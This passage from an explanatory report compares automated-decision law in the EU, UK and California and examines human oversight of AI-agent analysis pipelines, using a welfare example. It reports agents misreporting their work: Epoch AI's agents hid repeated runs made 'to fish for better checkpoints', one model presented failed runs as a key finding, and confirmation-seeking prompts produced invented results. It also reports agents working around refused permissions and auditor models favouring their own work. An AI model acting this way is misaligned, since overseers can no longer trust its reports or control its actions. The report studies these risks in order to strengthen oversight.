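The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. KIberblick reports that the postponement has been in force since July 2026.

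The AI Act also covers fewer systems than Article 22, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. It would probably not cover Robodebt's averaging, but it would cover a system that learned to predict overpayments.

### A comparison with California

California's rules on automated decision-making technology apply to businesses from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in important matters such as loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. For human involvement to count, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

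This test closely resembles the ICO's, but it has different consequences. A Californian business must tell people about the technology before using it, and must usually let them either opt out or appeal to a human reviewer. The rules do not bind government agencies, so if the cleaner lived in California, the rules might help her challenge a lender that relied on a faulty score, but not a welfare office that did the same.

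### The tests applied to the example pipeline

The results differ most clearly if a flag leads the agency to stop the cleaner's benefit, because that is a significant decision under both EU and UK law. The table shows the results as if the AI Act's postponed rules already applied.

| Arrangement | Article 22 of the GDPR | UK law and draft guidance | Article 14 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system stops benefits alone, and staff handle complaints | Solely automated, so the agency needs an authorising law | Solely automated, but usually lawful with the four safeguards | Can comply if trained staff can monitor, override and stop the system |
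| Staff check 10% of cases before benefits stop | Solely automated for the other 90% | Solely automated for the other 90% | Can comply if sampling is enough for the risk |
| A caseworker spends ten minutes on each flag and reads only the screen | Uncertain, because he may rely too heavily on the score | Uncertain, because he has authority but may lack training or relevant data | Depends on whether he can understand and override the output |
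| A trained caseworker rings the employer and can cancel the flag | A human decision | A human decision | Complies if the system's design also supports oversight |

The first arrangement shows the main difference between the EU and the UK. An EU agency could not use it without an authorising law, whereas a UK agency could use it if claimants could reach someone with the power to change the result. If an EU country passed such a law, the cleaner's position might be much the same in both places.

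If the flag triggers only a letter asking for proof of income, the agency can argue that nothing significant has happened yet. This argument is plausible for a claimant who can reply in five minutes, but less so for one who is in hospital and will lose the benefit if they don't reply. The ICO recognises that the same decision can affect people differently, and advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can reliably tell who will suffer a significant effect. The welfare agency could not tell from its records, which do not show who is in hospital.

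The ten-minute review is the most awkward case for all the tests. Suppose a UK court decides that the caseworker was meaningfully involved because he read the cleaner's file, saw two employers and confirmed the flag. The decision then counts as human, and the four safeguards do not apply. The cleaner can still appeal under ordinary welfare law, but she loses the specific right to have someone review what the software did. If the system had decided alone, the agency would have had to tell her about the decision, listen to her and let a person intervene, and she could have explained that she has only one job.

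## Automated analysis pipelines and AI agents

A court has to identify a decision before it can judge whether a person took part in it, and this can be hard in a long analysis pipeline. The caseworker who confirms the cleaner's flag chooses between two answers, but other people have already decided which records he sees, how the formula weighs them and which scores count as suspect. If the agency hands those earlier steps to AI agents, its staff may not know that there were choices to make. The same problem arises in pipelines that aren't used to assess individuals, such as those researchers use to find out whether a policy works.

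### Choices that settle the result early

Suppose the welfare agency wants to know whether it overpays claimants on short contracts more often than other claimants. An analyst has the files of 2,000 past investigations, half of them about people on short contracts. Some files contain no payslips. The analyst can leave these out, or count them as overpayments because the claimant never proved otherwise. The analyst must also decide whether to count overpayments of less than 50 dollars. The table shows how often the agency appears to have overpaid each group. All the figures are illustrative.

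| Files without payslips | Overpayments that count | Short contracts | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | All | 160 of 800 (20%) | 171 of 950 (18%) |
| Left out | 50 dollars or more | 80 of 800 (10%) | 152 of 950 (16%) |
| Counted as overpayments | All | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 221 of 1,000 (22%) |
| Counted as overpayments | 50 dollars or more | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 202 of 1,000 (20%) |

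Ignoring small overpayments reverses the result in the first row, and counting missing payslips as overpayments makes the gap much wider. None of the four versions has an arithmetic mistake, and a reviewer who reads only the conclusion can't tell which row it came from. Whether to ignore small sums is a matter of judgement, since recovering them may cost more than they are worth. Counting missing payslips against people is harder to defend, because someone with six employers has more payslips to lose, but Robodebt treated missing evidence in much the same way.

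A real pipeline contains many more choices. The agency has no record of who hid income on purpose, so the analyst needs a recorded fact to stand in for it (a proxy), such as the number of employers. Someone also decides whether to exclude people who have since moved abroad, whether a successful appeal changes an old label, and where to set the threshold. Ten choices with two options each allow 1,024 versions of one analysis.

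An honest analyst who analyses the data in only one way may still get a result that another reasonable method would have reversed. Trying many methods and reporting only the best result is worse. If two groups do not differ, a conventional statistical test will still show a difference 5% of the time. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false result is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Versions of one analysis use the same data, so they are not independent and the chance is lower, but it still rises with every version the analyst tries.

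### Many human teams, one dataset

Researchers measured how much human analysts' conclusions vary on the same data before they tested AI analysts. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) describe the best-known case, a 2018 study in which Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data on football referees and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they were, and nine did not. In 2022, Nate Breznau and colleagues reported a similar study of 73 teams, whose estimates on a question about immigration policy also varied widely.

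Bertran and colleagues attribute such disagreements to an accumulation of reasonable choices, which Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called the "garden of forking paths". *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) cites work that traced many of the differences to how analysts prepared and cleaned the data, a stage that readers of a finished report rarely see.

The effect of the analysts' own beliefs is less clear. Bertran and colleagues say that in the referee and immigration studies, analysts' expectations had little to do with their findings. But *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) cites a study in which researchers who opposed immigration tended to conclude that it reduces support for the welfare state, while those who favoured it tended to conclude the opposite from the same survey data.

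A human analyst therefore does not guarantee a single right answer. An agency normally hires one team and sees one result, so it never learns whether a second team would have disagreed.

### AI agents as analysts

In 2026 several groups gave the same task to AI agents. Each agent received a dataset and a question, then wrote and ran its own analysis. Bertran and colleagues carried out 4,946 runs with four language models on three datasets, including the one on referees. They told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, but let it decide how to clean the data and which variables and statistical method to use. The agents disagreed much as people had. On one question, about television news and political views, their estimates ranged from negative to positive.

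Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions. Some prompts called the hypothesis plausible or implausible, and others told the agent to look for analyses that would support it. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, with the prompt that pushed hardest for confirmation than with the most sceptical one. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible made a modest difference. A manager who asks an agent to "check whether" short contracts lead to overpayment therefore takes a smaller risk than one who keeps asking until it finds that they do.

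A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected a third of them for faults such as invented results. It rejected 57% of the runs under the prompt that pushed hardest for confirmation, compared with 23% under a neutral prompt. The audit reduced the effect of the instructions but did not remove it. An auditor who checks analyses one at a time can catch a bad method, but the analyses that pass may each be defensible, and the bias may come from which ones somebody chooses to report. The auditor was also one of the four models under test, and it rejected 18% of that model's runs, compared with between 26% and 48% of the others'. That model could have done better work, or the auditor could have judged its runs more leniently.

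These models date from 2025, and newer ones may produce fewer invalid analyses. They would still have to choose how to handle missing payslips, because the question doesn't specify how.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether an agent's assigned beliefs change its conclusions. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, agents with opposing beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data, in political science, public health, psychology and biology. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compared the coding agents Claude Code and Codex with human teams on immigration and social policy. Telling the agents to adopt an anti-immigration view changed their methods but did not shift their overall estimates or verdicts. According to the study, the main risk of bias is in drawing a conclusion from the estimates. The results may conflict because the experiments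 used different questions or prompts, so an agency would have to test its own agents.

Bertran and colleagues propose using agents to expose the problem, by running many versions of an analysis and publishing all the results. The researchers tried a version of this by giving agents the method that one human team in the referee study had documented. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's, so the choices the team had left unstated made little difference. The welfare agency could likewise publish all four rows of its table, and it would then find it hard to justify treating people on short contracts more strictly.

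Such an exercise covers only the choices someone thinks to list. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of 1,120 items recovered from Bertran and colleagues' agents fell outside their fixed list of choices. In one of its examples, an unlisted choice changed the conclusion.

### More analyses than anyone can read

The main difference between agents and human analysts is how much they produce. A person who took a week over each version of an analysis would need nearly 20 years to complete 1,024 versions. A hundred agents working in parallel, each taking an hour per version, would finish in about eleven hours. A reviewer who spent half an hour on each result would need 512 hours, or about 13 working weeks. These figures are illustrative, but they show why people will usually read only the results that someone has selected for them and the agent's summary of how it produced them.

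An AI agent's summary of its own work may be misleading. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the research group Epoch AI gave two agents 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better way of training a language model. The best result achieved 15% of the improvement in a recent paper by human researchers. When the agents struggled, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would produce a better score. One agent, Fable 5, described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and the other agent's write-up did not mention them.

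Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue, and leave open whether the agents were cheating or confused. Either way, a reviewer who read only the write-ups would have missed the evidence, which was in the record of what the agents had done. In the example pipeline, an agent might truthfully report that it had "matched employers across databases" even though it had split some of them in two.

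### Approval fatigue

Developers of AI agents try to keep people in control by having agents ask permission before taking certain actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that users then have to both review the code an agent writes and approve its actions while it writes. People pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. Writers on agents use the term "approval fatigue" for when users stop looking closely at what they are approving.

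*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in one session. In 31, the approval request contained too little information. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Since all 290 reports describe something that went wrong, they can't show how often approval prevents harm.

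*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' requests for approval, suggests that a long run of approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than trust. The practitioners also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do. Agents are designed to look for another way to finish a task when they are refused something. Suppose a manager at the welfare agency refuses an agent access to medical records, and it instead estimates who is ill from gaps in their work history. The agent has stayed within its permissions, but the manager did not want it to use illness at all.

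Experienced Claude Code users are more likely than beginners to let it act without asking for approval, but they also interrupt it more often. They may have moved from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed, which could be a better use of their attention. The figures do not show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

Permission requests are a poor way to oversee analysis. They are meant to stop an agent from doing something dangerous, such as deleting files or sending data elsewhere. Leaving the files without payslips out of the analysis poses no such danger, so an agent could reverse the agency's finding without asking permission.

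### Whether agents erode the skills that oversight needs

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further and argue that supervising agents makes people worse at it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Overseeing an agent requires knowledge of the work, sustained attention and an understanding of what the agent is doing.
2. People keep these abilities by doing the work and thinking it through themselves.
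3. Agents take over the work and leave people to approve it.
4. So people who oversee agents gradually lose the abilities that oversight requires.

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's ironies of automation to agents. As evidence, they cite studies of skill loss and over-reliance, and research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite developers' accounts of how tedious it is to supervise agents, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

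The evidence supports the third step of the argument better than its conclusion. Developers clearly rely on shortcuts, but busy people did so before agents existed. Brain connectivity during essay writing is weak evidence of whether someone would spot a wrongly joined record. The best evidence of skill loss comes from the colonoscopy studies, and it is mixed. Agents are also too new for anyone to have studied their overseers for long. The risk is serious, but nobody yet knows how large it is or how quickly it develops.

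Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility that the problem reinforces itself if developers treat approval as a sign of good work. Developers train models partly on people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training may reward confident summaries and simplified plans, which make the next reviewer's job harder.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person is expected to authorise as they happen. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The behaviour of experienced Claude Code users gives the objection some support, though adapting to an agent is different from catching its errors.

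Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. But they reply that people need to be alert to use an explanation, and that an explanation can also anchor them to a wrong answer. Better screens also would not help someone who has been approving requests all day. That person needs breaks, shifts and a manager who does not reward speed.

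The most ambitious objection is that human oversight will become obsolete once AI systems are aligned, meaning that they reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated the advances this would require, and that training on people's preferences is a poor substitute for oversight if those people no longer judge carefully. Forking paths are another reason for doubt, because even a perfectly obedient agent would have to decide whether a missing payslip counts as an overpayment, and the agency may never have said what it wants.

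Many of their remedies would suit the welfare agency. An agent could finish a whole stage before presenting its changes, so that a reviewer reads one coherent batch instead of fifty requests. Someone could compare the agent's summary with its raw log. Caseworkers could spend one day a fortnight judging claims without a score, which would keep them in practice and give the agency decisions to compare with the pipeline's. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how long reviewers take and how often they disagree with the agent, but admit that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data.

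### What happened when a company doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where any quick decline in the quality of work from less human review should have been visible. In June 2025, the company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. Ten months later, the average had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 changes per active developer per month. He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.09, the latter being the full increase.

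The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of changes, so the company relied on software to review code.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that an automated reviewer checked | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The typical reviewer also approved about twice as many changes without comment. Yet the share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against the more alarming predictions, because a large organisation greatly reduced how much of its code people read and its work did not suddenly get worse by these measures.

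An agency can learn less from this result about unreviewed analysis, because people reverse a change only if they notice that something is wrong. They often notice faulty software when a program crashes or a customer complains, but a faulty analysis can produce a tidy table every month. The name-matching script would run for years without an error message and would look excellent by this measure. He and colleagues write that their measures miss defects, incidents and how easy the code is to maintain, and that they cannot rule out a loss of quality. The company was also an unusually favourable place to use AI, with many new projects and no limit on spending.

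Human review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those that did. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, so a few very active people may account for it. The review rate was below 30% among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators".

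### Epoch AI's tests of research work

Epoch AI tested the quality of agents' work by giving models tasks that its own staff regularly do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. It examined the results closely and graded them by the standard it applies to employees. In October 2026 the best two models met 65% of that standard on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the average for Fable 5.2 was 82%, but that none of the six models in that round fully met the standard on any task. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any plan to have agents check their own work.

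One error from the October round closely resembles the choice about missing payslips. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their text limits so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A person reading only the conclusion would have had no reason to doubt it.

These tests do not show that agents are generally bad at analysis. They come from one small organisation, and Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, including data analysis, than on open-ended ones. Epoch also removed a chart-making task because a model could now usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, so the remaining tasks are the harder ones. An agent that fails to meet an employer's standard can still be useful if somebody corrects its work.

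The results are compatible with those of He and colleagues. Epoch's staff found faults because they graded the work by hand, whereas the software company counted only the faults that someone noticed. An agency that runs agents without close review would also count only the faults someone noticed, so a low error count would be weak evidence that its analyses were sound.

### The example pipeline, stage by stage

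No single check suits all seven stages of the example pipeline, because each stage has different errors and different people who can answer for it.

| Stage | Who can answer for it | Who may be harmed | What a claimant could contest | Check that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The official who chose the databases | People whose records are incomplete, such as recent arrivals | Whether a record is hers and whether the agency may use it | Approval of each new database |
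| Cleaning | The engineer, and the manager who accepted the matching rules | People with several employers or unusual spellings | The joined record, if she can see it | Automatic tests on known difficult cases |
| Labelling past cases | The analysts who set the labelling rules | Groups that caseworkers used to investigate most | A wrong label on her own old claim | Sampling, with a second analyst labelling the same cases |
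| Training a model | The data scientist | Groups for whom the proxies work badly | The use of a particular fact, if the agency publishes the list | Automatic tests of error rates, and a record of every version tried |
| Setting a threshold | The manager | Honest claimants just above the cut-off | Little on her own, though a court or council could review it | Approval by a named person who gives written reasons |
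| Flagging claims | The caseworker, or the manager if nobody reviews flags | People whose circumstances the form does not capture | The flag itself, with evidence such as payslips | Approval of each flag, and sampling of unflagged claims |
| Sending letters | The official in charge of correspondence | People who are ill or read the language poorly | The deadline and the demand for proof | Approval of the wording, and an automatic stop if numbers jump |

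Approval works best for choices that are rare and affect many people. The manager may set the threshold only twice a year, so she can spend a day on it and read the error rates for each group, but nobody can give that much attention to each of 57,500 flags.

Automatic tests are suited to errors that people can describe in advance. The engineer could invent records for 500 claimants, including some with one employer whose name is spelled two ways, and block any script that counts the two spellings as separate jobs. Once written, the test takes almost no effort to repeat, and it works equally well on a script written by an agent.

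Sampling can find errors that nobody expected. Suppose split employer names cause 2% of all flags. A caseworker who reads 40 flagged files a day will see fewer than one such case a day on average and probably won't notice a pattern. An analyst who telephones the employers in a random sample of 400 flags can expect to find about eight such cases, and the chance of finding none is about one in 3,000.

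A record of choices helps after something has gone wrong. Darapaneni and colleagues use the term "decision–action lineage" for an auditable chain from the source data to an action and its effects. For the cleaner, it would show which two records the script joined, under what rule, who accepted that rule and what else they tried. Such a record should cover Floridi and Taddeo's three axes: where the data came from, how the algorithm used them and who approved the practice. Software should write the record automatically, since an agent's own account may leave out something important.

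As the table shows, claimants can contest the least in the middle of the pipeline. If analysts wrongly labelled thousands of other people's claims, the cleaner's score could rise, but she would never hear about the errors and can't appeal against a stranger's label. Individual appeals therefore cannot protect claimants from faults in labelling and training. Someone with access to the whole system, such as an outside auditor, has to look for those faults.

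If agents clean the data, label it and train the model, three of the people who could answer for those stages are no longer involved. Under Floridi's faultless responsibility, everyone still involved would be responsible by default, but a manager might then have to answer for a script she has never read. To satisfy the tracing condition, the agency would have to name someone for each stage who understands what the agent built there. If it can't, it has a good reason not to use that automated stage yet.

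### Judging people and producing findings

The example pipeline flags people, whereas the study of short contracts produces a finding. The risks overlap, but only a wrong flag singles out a particular person who can object to it. The special conditions on automated decisions in data protection law also do not apply to the finding, because it is not a decision about a person.

A finding can still harm people later. Suppose the agency relies on the version in which 36% of short-contract workers appear to have been overpaid, and lowers its threshold for flagging anyone on a short contract. The cleaner can contest her flag, but the investigator who hears her will probably treat the finding as fact.

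Research findings therefore need safeguards before anyone acts on them. The analyst can write down the main choices before seeing any results, which makes it harder to pick a convenient analysis afterwards. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to disclose the exact prompts they gave an agent, along with the code and data. A second team can also repeat the work, since there is usually time to do so. Approving the final report adds much less protection, because the reviewer sees only one of the defensible analyses.

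People judged by a pipeline need a way to be heard, since no statistical check can show that the cleaner has only one job. Running many versions of the pipeline can still help decide which claims need attention. If 1,010 of the 1,024 versions flag one claimant and only 300 flag another, the second flag depends heavily on arbitrary choices, and a caseworker should review it before anyone sends a letter. This might not help the cleaner, because all 1,024 versions may flag her if they use the same name-matching script.
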